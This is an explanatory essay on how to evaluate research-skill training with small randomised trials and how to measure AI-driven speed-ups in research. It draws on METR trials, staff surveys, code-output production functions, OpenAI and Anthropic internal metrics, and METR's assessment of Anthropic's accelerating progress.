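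His proposed experiment came closer to testing that. A large group would spend a few months on hard problems from several very different domains, with each person taking the domains in a random order. Suppose half the group does physics puzzles first and the other half does them last, after practising on strategy games and mathematics. If the second half does clearly better on the same puzzles, practice in the other domains has probably carried over. Participants would also predict whether their current approach to each problem would succeed. A separate control group would do none of the training, to show how much people improve without it.

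The random order is useful because it separates the benefit of practice from the difficulty of the problems. It doesn't distinguish better thinking from greater confidence or persistence, although a gain in persistence would also be valuable. The experiment would also take months of many people's time.

In *Rationality Research Report* (2024), published six months after the proposal, Arnold narrowed his aim to teaching skills for solving confusing problems and said he would no longer focus on helping people work out their goals. He also said he had done little on the project for a while and had then spent six weeks exploring it, so his six-month limit had passed after only a few weeks of concentrated work. A stopping rule for a training method should specify an amount of practice as well as a date.

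In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*, Arnold describes practising on physics puzzles, difficult science questions, and puzzle and strategy games. The most important skill he was trying to learn was finding useful approaches to problems that look hopeless. He also estimated a 10% chance that, in a particular week six months later, he would advise a colleague to make several plans and choose the best. He did so more than once that week. That suggests the habit had lasted, but it doesn't show that his colleagues' plans improved.

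He later said the exercises had helped him get better at finding software bugs, but he thought part of the improvement came from being more motivated. One person's experience can't show how much each contributed. Arnold's list of later instalments of *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* includes a workshop report and essays on particular skills, but no results from the randomised experiment.

The critic who said that feedback loops need a known target gave Charles Darwin as an example. When Darwin set out on the *Beagle*, he assumed, as most naturalists did, that species never changed. He could check his predictions about rock formations, but no exercise with a known answer would have prompted him to ask whether species changed. The critic thinks early-stage science often requires people to stay confused for years, with little to show for it. People rewarded for clear progress in training might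 learn to settle too soon for a question they can answer.

Arnold replied that he was designing training, not telling scientists how to do their research. He thought people were already drifting towards experiments with quick results, and hoped better training would make vaguer problems less daunting. Another participant, who shared some of the critic's doubts, pointed out that Michael Faraday got excellent feedback from his experiments and was also very good at finding the next question.

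Faraday shows that quick feedback need not make someone a worse scientist. But the objection does limit what the proposed experiment could prove. The experiment would use only problems with known answers, so even a clear success wouldn't show whether anyone had become better at choosing questions.

### Why small trials rarely settle the matter

Suppose that a programme randomly assigns 20 people to training and 20 to a waiting list, then gives all of them the same research task. To compare results across different tasks, researchers usually express the effect of training in standard deviations:

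d = (average score with training − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of scores

An effect of 0.3 would mean that the average trained person did better than about 62% of untrained people. That would be a worthwhile gain from a short course, but it would be hard to notice given the ordinary differences between people.

With n people in each group, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of √(2/n), measured in the same units as d. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. For an 80% chance of reaching that level, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) gives

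n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

A trial needs about 174 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. With 20 people per group, it can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 or more, which few short courses are likely to produce. An effect of that size would put the average trained person ahead of about 82% of untrained people.

If the true effect is 0.3, the trial with 20 people per group has only about a 16% chance of finding a significant difference. A funder who initially saw a 50% chance that the training has an effect of this size and a 50% chance that it has none should still put the chance of an effect at about 47% after a non-significant result. A significant positive result would exaggerate the effect, because only a measured effect of at least 0.62, more than double the true one, would be significant.

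The same arithmetic applies to near-miss studies. With 63 people on a waiting list and 63 who just got in, researchers could reliably detect an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations. If 80% of one group and 70% of the other work in alignment, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling results from several programmes, although this makes it harder to tell which programmes work.

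### Trials a small programme can afford

A programme can still learn something by **staggering its starts**. Suppose it has 40 good applicants and room for 20 at a time. It draws lots to decide who starts in January and who starts in July, and gives everyone the same research task in June. The July group's results show how applicants do without the training, and everyone still gets to take it. The programme would have to ask the July group not to take a similar course while they wait.

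Kidd objects to randomising admissions at MATS because mentors are volunteers who want to choose the best people, and because he thinks there may be only a few years left to prepare for very powerful AI. A staggered start would delay half the participants by six months, which would matter if so little time is left. A selective programme could let mentors fill most places as usual and fill the rest by lottery among applicants the mentors consider equally good, though this would leave fewer people to compare.

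Everyone should also do a similar task before the first group starts. If scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score cuts the number of people needed per group to detect an effect of 0.3 from 174 to about 89. Three intakes of 40 people would then be enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.37, which is still large for a short course but much more plausible than 0.9.

The June task might ask people to find the flaws in an unpublished paper, or to design an experiment to test whether a new probe detects lies. **Blind grading** means the graders don't know who wrote each answer or who has had the training. Fellows at MATS already write research plans that alumni grade, and the median score in one cohort was 76 out of 100. But the grades can't show what the training added unless people on a waiting list write plans too.

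Graders also disagree. If half the variation in one grader's scores reflects that grader's opinion, as was roughly true of NeurIPS reviewers, a trial needs about 350 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations in real skill. Averaging the scores of four independent graders reduces this to about 220 per group. Paying three more graders to score each answer is probably cheaper than recruiting another 260 people across the two groups.

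It is less clear what the grades should measure. MATS found that fellows' grades for research plans were only weakly related to their mentors' ratings of them. The ratings may not be the better measure, since mentors' scores for different qualities mostly reflected one overall impression. A programme could instead use tasks with a known answer, such as finding an error that the organisers planted in a paper, and give graders a short list of what a good answer contains. That would make grading more reliable but would not test how well people choose research questions.

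Short-term scores may not last, so the programme should also **fix its follow-up dates in advance**. Before the first group starts, it could commit to checking publications after one year and jobs after eighteen months, define in writing what counts as a publication, and arrange for someone who doesn't know who took part to do the counting. In a staggered trial, the July group will also have had the training by the time of these checks, so the long-term comparison needs to use applicants who narrowly missed out on a place.

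Fixed dates also make different years comparable. In the second MATS survey, 33% of the most recent cohort had published since the programme, compared with 75% of a cohort two intakes earlier. The newer fellows had had less time to write, so the programme may not have become worse. Staff who could choose the date after seeing the results could make almost any cohort look successful by waiting longer.

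## How much faster do researchers work with AI tools?

Recent estimates of how much AI speeds up technical work range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up. The tools improved quickly over the period these estimates cover, but people have also used "speed-up" to mean several different things. AI tools should still be easier to test than training programmes, because a researcher can use a tool for one task and do the next without it.

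### Four meanings of speed-up

Suppose a researcher runs four experiments in a 40-hour week. Each takes five hours of programming and five hours of other work, such as deciding what to test and interpreting the results. She then gets an AI tool that makes her programming eight times faster but doesn't speed up the other work.

With an AI tool, a researcher now takes about 5.6 hours to run an experiment instead of 10. She runs six a week, which leaves a little over six hours of her work week. She spends that time having the tool build dashboards for her data, which would have taken her 50 hours by hand.

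Her four original experiments are worth 10 units each. She chose the most promising ones first, so the two extra ones are worth only 5 each, and the dashboards are worth 6 in total. The value of her week's work has gone from 40 units to 56.

| Quantity | Question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a fixed task | How much faster does she write the same program? | 8 times |
| Volume of output | How much more code does she produce? | 4 times |
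| Value of output | How much more is her week's work worth? | 1.4 times |
| Equivalent speed | Without AI, how much faster would she have to do everything to be as useful? | 1.8 times |

Her equivalent speed is higher than her gain in value because extra work is worth less. If she did everything 1.8 times as fast by hand, she would run 7.2 experiments, and those beyond the fourth would be worth 5 units each, so the total would again be 56 units. Equivalent speed is the most useful of these figures for predicting how fast research will go, because it treats the tool as if it made a person faster at everything. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody actually speeds up at everything equally.

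### The bottleneck formula

The tool made her programming eight times faster but made a whole experiment less than twice as fast. If p is the share of her time that programming took before AI, and s is how much faster it has become, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If programming is half the work and a tool makes it eight times faster, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. Even if the tool programmed instantly, the speedup would be only 2, because the other five hours of every experiment would remain.

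The estimated speedup depends on whether p, the share of time spent on a task, is measured before or after people start using AI. Cunningham (2026) discusses this in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*. When a researcher uses the tool, programming is only 11% of the time an experiment takes. Using 11% as p in the formula would give a speedup of only 1.1 times.

The formula also assumes that she keeps doing the same mix of work, but people tend to do more of the tasks that have become faster. METR (2026) therefore compares two sets of tasks. Her old week of four experiments took 40 hours by hand and would take 22.5 with AI, a speed-up of 1.8. Her new week, with six experiments and the dashboards, takes 40 hours with AI and would have taken 110 by hand, a speed-up of 2.75. Under some simplifying assumptions, equivalent speed lies between the speed-ups on the old and new tasks.

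The range widens when AI helps much more with some tasks than with others. In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take one hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour. The speed-up is 1.67 on the mix of tasks the engineer did before AI and 3 on the mix done with it. If the value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, it rises by a factor of 2.24.

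A "Cadillac task" is METR's term for a task that people do only because AI has made it easy. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began using an AI agent to build personal apps that would once have taken him months. He had done almost no such programming before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much to him, even though he could have claimed an enormous speed-up.

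Cadillac tasks are a particular problem for estimates based on records of AI use. A METR researcher analysed the transcripts of seven technical staff who used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that their AI-assisted tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI. METR (2026) treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the staff's actual productivity gains, because they leave out the work people did without AI.

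### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers had to define each task before the toss, so they couldn't make AI look better by choosing easier tasks for it or splitting one task into several.

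Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from AI. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might help much more with a small or unfamiliar project.

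The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial doesn't show how AI tools affect developers' speed now. It is still good evidence about how well people can judge their own speed. METR knows of no other study that compared developers' own estimates with the results of a field experiment for the same people on the same measure.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. The estimates alone don't establish this, since both intervals include zero, but METR also argues that the trial probably missed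 much of the work that AI speeds up most.

The trial lost developers who refused to work without AI, and it also lost some of the participants' tasks. In surveys, 30–50% of participants told METR that they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

Leaving tasks out of a trial can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on seven of them and by 80% on the other three. It saves 31% across all ten, but if he leaves those three out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

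METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

The missing developers and tasks make METR's estimates too low only if developers could roughly tell which tasks AI speeds up. In the first trial, they were wrong about whether it helped at all. But the tools had improved by the second trial, and a developer who expects AI to cut a task from twenty hours to two is probably at least partly right.

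METR is considering several other designs. If it chose the tasks itself, developers could not withhold any, but the tasks might be less like their real work. It could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. That would solve the problem of withheld tasks, but even more developers would refuse to take part.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are the most common way of measuring developers' productivity, according to a review cited in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of AI tools at Microsoft. Surveys are cheap to run, and nobody has to give up AI to take part.

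Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. One question was about speed, or how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three others were about value:

- How many months would they have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's?
- What fraction of the value would they have produced without AI?
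- If their team had to replace them with people exactly like them but without AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?"

The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR had expected value to rise less than speed, since people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up even when those tasks matter less. The median estimates of the gain in value were 1.3 times for March 2025 (made in retrospect), 2 times for March 2026, and 2.5 times for March 2027 (a prediction).

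Some of the answers were inconsistent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have produced about half the value in one month, but the answers to those two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected people to give higher numbers when they imagined copies of themselves, because several people working in parallel waste some effort on coordination. The numbers were not clearly higher, which suggests that many respondents were giving a general impression of AI's usefulness.

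METR found its respondents mainly through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

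The survey's estimate of 1.3 times for March 2025 is close to the speedup that developers in the first trial believed they were getting at the time, when AI was actually slowing them down. The survey covered different people doing different work, so its estimate could still be right, but self-reports may agree only because they share the same error.

### Anthropic's survey of its staff

Surveys also influence decisions about safety. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. This differs from asking how much faster people work, but it raises many of the same problems because it also relies on staff to judge an AI system's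 usefulness.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 respondents had put it at 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

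Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. The survey's wording may have influenced the other participants too, because a heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

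METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. It based its agreement mainly on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. METR recommended surveying more people, using neutral wording, and letting them answer with any percentage. It also pointed out that AI might carry out every experiment while people still chose the direction of the research. That would fall short of full automation but could speed up research enormously.

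### Could the gain be fourfold?

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that this is very unlikely to be true in the most natural sense, which is that AI helped Anthropic as much as if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt calls this "serial labor acceleration", which is the same as equivalent speed.

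He checks the claim by working out how fast AI would be improving if it were true. In his rough model, research on better algorithms speeds up by

(speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If researchers worked four times as fast with the same computers, this research would go 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. Overall progress would then be ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or just over 1.75, times as fast.

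Anthropic said it was well short of doubling its overall pace, and that doubling it would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed, or a gain of about 40 times. In Greenblatt's model, a gain of a little over 5 times would be enough, so he doubts that the survey was measuring equivalent speed. He guessed that the speedup was about 1.55 times for all staff and 1.75 times for research engineering, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

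The check depends on the exponents, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for the researchers' share. With 0.3, making researchers four times faster would raise the overall pace by a factor of only 1.3, which is consistent with Anthropic being well short of doubling it. But making them about 21 times faster would then be enough to double the pace, so Anthropic's figure of roughly 40 would still look odd.

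Anthropic staff have since reported even larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. In Greenblatt's model, a true 12-fold productivity gain would make progress almost three times as fast. The self-reports again look high, though the figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the staff estimate describes only the newest model and METR's covers a whole year.

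But Greenblatt's estimates may have been too low. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Eight times as much code

In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the gain without relying on people's impressions of their own productivity. Anthropic had reported that its average contributor merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

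To get from code to research, Kwa used a production function, which is a formula for how much useful output people get from given amounts of different inputs. His simplest one is the Cobb–Douglas function:

research output = C^β × N^(1−β)

C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^β. That factor is about 2.3 if β is 0.4, and 2.8 if β is 0.5, the value Kwa uses. If β were one third, the factor would be exactly 2, so his conclusion that output more than doubles holds only if researchers spent more than a third of their time on code.

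The bottleneck formula gave only 1.8 for a share of 0.5 because it assumes that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In a Cobb–Douglas function, extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. For example, a researcher who can easily try ten versions of an experiment may not need to think as long about which to try.

Kwa argues that the eightfold rise in code rules out the assumption that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work as before. If that assumption held and researchers spent half their time on coding, even instant programming could only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. To produce eight times as much, researchers must be using more code per project, or writing code that their projects don't need.

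He then tried a more general formula, known as a constant elasticity of substitution function:

research output = [βC^ρ + (1 − β)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The number σ measures how easily code can replace other work. At 0 the proportions are fixed, and at 1 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done. For any σ, he can then work out how much faster programming must have become to produce eight times as much code. His method gives these results for a code share of 0.4:

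| σ | How much faster programming became | Share of time now spent on code | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 times | 11% | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 40% | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 74% | 2.3 times |

The gain hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects almost cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, researchers respond to faster programming by moving their time elsewhere, so programming must have become enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code. A much smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because they then spend most of their time on it. The stability is partly luck, since Kwa shows that the effects cancel best when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to 8.

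### Is the new code worth as much as the old?

Kwa's conclusion is more sensitive to the quality of the code, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. For ten developers in METR's first trial, he estimates that finished code was about 1.8 times as long with AI, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 2.6. If that were also true at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be about 4.4-fold, and with a code share of 0.4 the gain would be 4.4^0.4, or 1.8. At that share, the gain falls below 2 if AI code is more than about 1.4 times as long as handwritten code.

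The amount of code per contributor rose to 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of this rise, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period and he doesn't think the newer models write much wordier code.

Much of the new code may also be worth little. Kwa has seen colleagues generate a diagram of all the dependencies in a project, or redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Other companies also have trouble valuing their extra code. A participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) could not put a monetary value on the lines of code that AI added. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, 59% of respondents said their tasks that week had created experiments and learning with no tangible value yet. That answer is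 less damaging for researchers, since experiments are part of their job.

Nate Rush, who co-led METR's first trial, agrees that a twofold gain is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary, and that about half of what remains might have very little value. The increase in useful code would then be 8 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 2, or about 2.7 times. With a code share of 0.4, the gain would be about 1.5 times, close to Greenblatt's guess. Rush also questions whose code the average includes. If much of the new code comes from people who build products, the increase is weak evidence about research.

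Kwa also treats the time researchers spend on code as evidence that the code is valuable. But they may spend that time because programming with AI is fun, or because their employer counts merged code. The developers in METR's first trial used AI on most tasks where it was allowed, even though it slowed them down.

Kwa may also have underestimated the gain, because he assumes that AI doesn't speed up the rest of a researcher's work. If it made that work 1.3 times faster, the figure of 2.3 would rise to 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5. The eightfold rise is good evidence of a substantial gain, but it doesn't show that the gain is more than twofold, because the answer depends heavily on the quality of code that outsiders can't inspect.

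### What each method can establish

Each method gives an answer of its own, and the error comes mostly from reading it as equivalent speed.

| Method | What it can establish | Likely error as a measure of equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether AI makes particular tasks faster | Too low if people keep back the tasks AI helps most, too high if the tasks exclude work AI can't help with |
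| Transcripts of AI use | Roughly how long AI-assisted tasks would have taken by hand | Too high |
| Survey about speed | How much faster people think they do their present tasks | Too high |
| Survey about value | How much more useful people think they are | Probably too high, but by less |
| Amount of merged code | How much more code people produce | Too high unless adjusted for code's share of the work and for its quality, too low if AI also helps with other work |

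A research team could better estimate its own speedup by combining methods. For a rough lower limit, it could first record how its members divide their time without AI. It could then take a fixed set of each kind of task, toss a coin to decide which tasks are done with AI, and put the measured speedups into the bottleneck formula. For an upper limit, the team could estimate how long its present work would have taken by hand. For the researcher with the dashboards, the limits would be 1.8 and 2.75. The limits would be less reliable for a team whose members misjudge where AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

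## Is AI research as a whole moving faster, and how can anyone tell?

Even an accurate figure for how much faster a research team works doesn't show how much faster its company's models improve. The team may finish its code sooner and then wait for computers to run it on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) points out that researchers have to design an improvement, build the means to test it, catch its bugs and fit it into a main training run. A delay at any of these steps holds up the improved model.

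To tell whether a whole company is speeding up, people can look at its inputs, its research process or its results. Inputs include staff, computing power, data and AI agents. The process includes writing code, running experiments and choosing which ideas to pursue. Results are the improvements in the models. Only results show directly that progress has sped up, but they don't show why.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

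Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a company whose models have started to improve twice as fast. Like Greenblatt, she attributes progress to better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the whole speed-up has to come from better algorithms. Algorithmic progress then has to become 2.5 times as fast if it provided two thirds of the old progress, and 3 times as fast if it provided half. Cotra also estimates about 2.5 to 3.

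Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, then under the Cobb–Douglas formula the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labour, so labour has to become about 6 to 9 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 4–9 times because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. She raises her guess to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need increasing help to maintain the new pace.

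She notes that this agrees well with the twelvefold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. But in Greenblatt's model, doubling the overall pace requires anywhere from a 3.7-fold to a 21-fold gain in labour, depending on the exponent that sets how much labour matters. A reported gain of 5-fold or 20-fold would therefore have agreed with a doubling about as well.

### What OpenAI measures inside the company

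OpenAI's inputs have grown quickly. In mid-August 2026, its agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour in the research organisation. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in August. These figures measure how long the agents ran and what that would cost a customer, so both rise even when an agent spends all night on a hopeless approach.

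Success rates say more about the process. In its November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. It varied widely by type of work:

| Research task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
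| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If every step must succeed to produce a better model, the weakest categories may limit progress more than the strongest ones help it.

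Success rates can also change because researchers change which tasks they give agents. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones, and researchers at first give them equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 40%. If four fifths of the tasks later become routine, the rate rises to 52%, although the agents are no better. OpenAI warns about this effect. It could also hide an improvement if the tasks get harder, and the September report describes researchers giving agents more complex work as the year went on.

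For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's other signs of a faster process need similar care. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more computing power than in 2025. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help declined, and one team stopped holding advice sessions because so few people came. These drops in demand for help are better evidence that agents had removed a real delay, though OpenAI can't convert them into a rate of progress.

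OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. So the median respondent considered a team at 60% of its size with agents about as good as a full team without them. By that estimate, one person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them (1 ÷ 0.6).

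The two answers can be combined in a Cobb–Douglas formula. They agree with each other if labour has a share of 0.41 and computing power 0.59:

0.6^0.41 ≈ 0.7^0.59 ≈ 0.81

The agents would then multiply the team's output by 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.23, which is far less than doubling it. This is a rough calculation from hypothetical trades, and people may have been reluctant to trade away their colleagues. But it is harder to give a carelessly large number when asked what you would sacrifice than when asked about productivity.

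OpenAI staff said people still came up with most of the main ideas behind two of its recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers who worked on safety, or on training after the initial stage, credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the initial stage said they had developed ideas together with an AI agent.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic keeps an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it.

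The share of work that Claude leads doesn't translate directly into speed. If 26% of the work took no human time and nothing else changed, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. The real figure could be lower, because people spend time supervising the work Claude leads, or higher, because Claude also helps with the rest.

The index has also led to forecasts. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI quoted on the blog thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such dates depend heavily on the curve used to extrapolate. If February's share was 1%, a straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50% in about February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve reaches it in about October 2026. Yet staff told METR that autumn that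 AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

### How test scores become a rate of progress

Measuring model capabilities over several years takes more than one benchmark, because on any single benchmark early models get nearly every question wrong and later ones get nearly every question right. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the best-known index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which adds many internal benchmarks, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

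Both use item response theory, a method from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a common form of it for a related index of mathematical ability:

P(model i answers question j correctly) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1 and the model's ability is 2 units above the difficulty, the chance is 88%. A computer fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' results link their tests. Epoch AI then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

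"Twice as fast" on such an index means twice as many points a year, which is meaningful only if a point stands for the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. METR's time horizon, another measure Epoch AI uses, shows how much the scale matters. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half its attempts. Suppose it goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours over equal periods. Measured in hours, the gains are 1, 2 and 4, so progress seems to accelerate. On a logarithmic scale, which Epoch AI uses, every doubling counts the same, so progress is steady.

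### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, counts of code, and internal surveys. It also held about fifteen interviews with key staff, although these excluded some especially sensitive subjects.

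Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast on the AECI after October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It limits this claim to well-specified tasks.

METR then looked for the cause of the faster progress. Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout, so the earlier rate of progress already reflected that growth. Computing power could therefore explain the faster progress only if it had started growing faster, and METR is confident that the growth of training compute did not speed up.

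In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez mentions a burst of hiring, a new source of data and a research breakthrough as other possible causes of the acceleration. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is the process in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) By her account of METR's findings, these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR itself thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025.

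METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the old pace is 1 and the present pace is 2, AI provides 0.8 of the extra 1. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI multiplies the company's progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The old pace may already include some help that AI gave before October 2025.

The staff's twelvefold estimate had little influence on this judgement. It came from informal polls on the company's Slack and, The Indian Express notes, was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because a gain for individuals isn't the same as a speedup of the whole company.

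### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public version gives the index result but omits most of the reasoning behind the 80% attribution and most of the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis led METR to say, without much confidence, that it saw nothing likely to stop progress over the next twelve months.

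A reader therefore can't check whether METR gave enough weight to hiring or new data. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different percentage. But METR kept the right to disclose which findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

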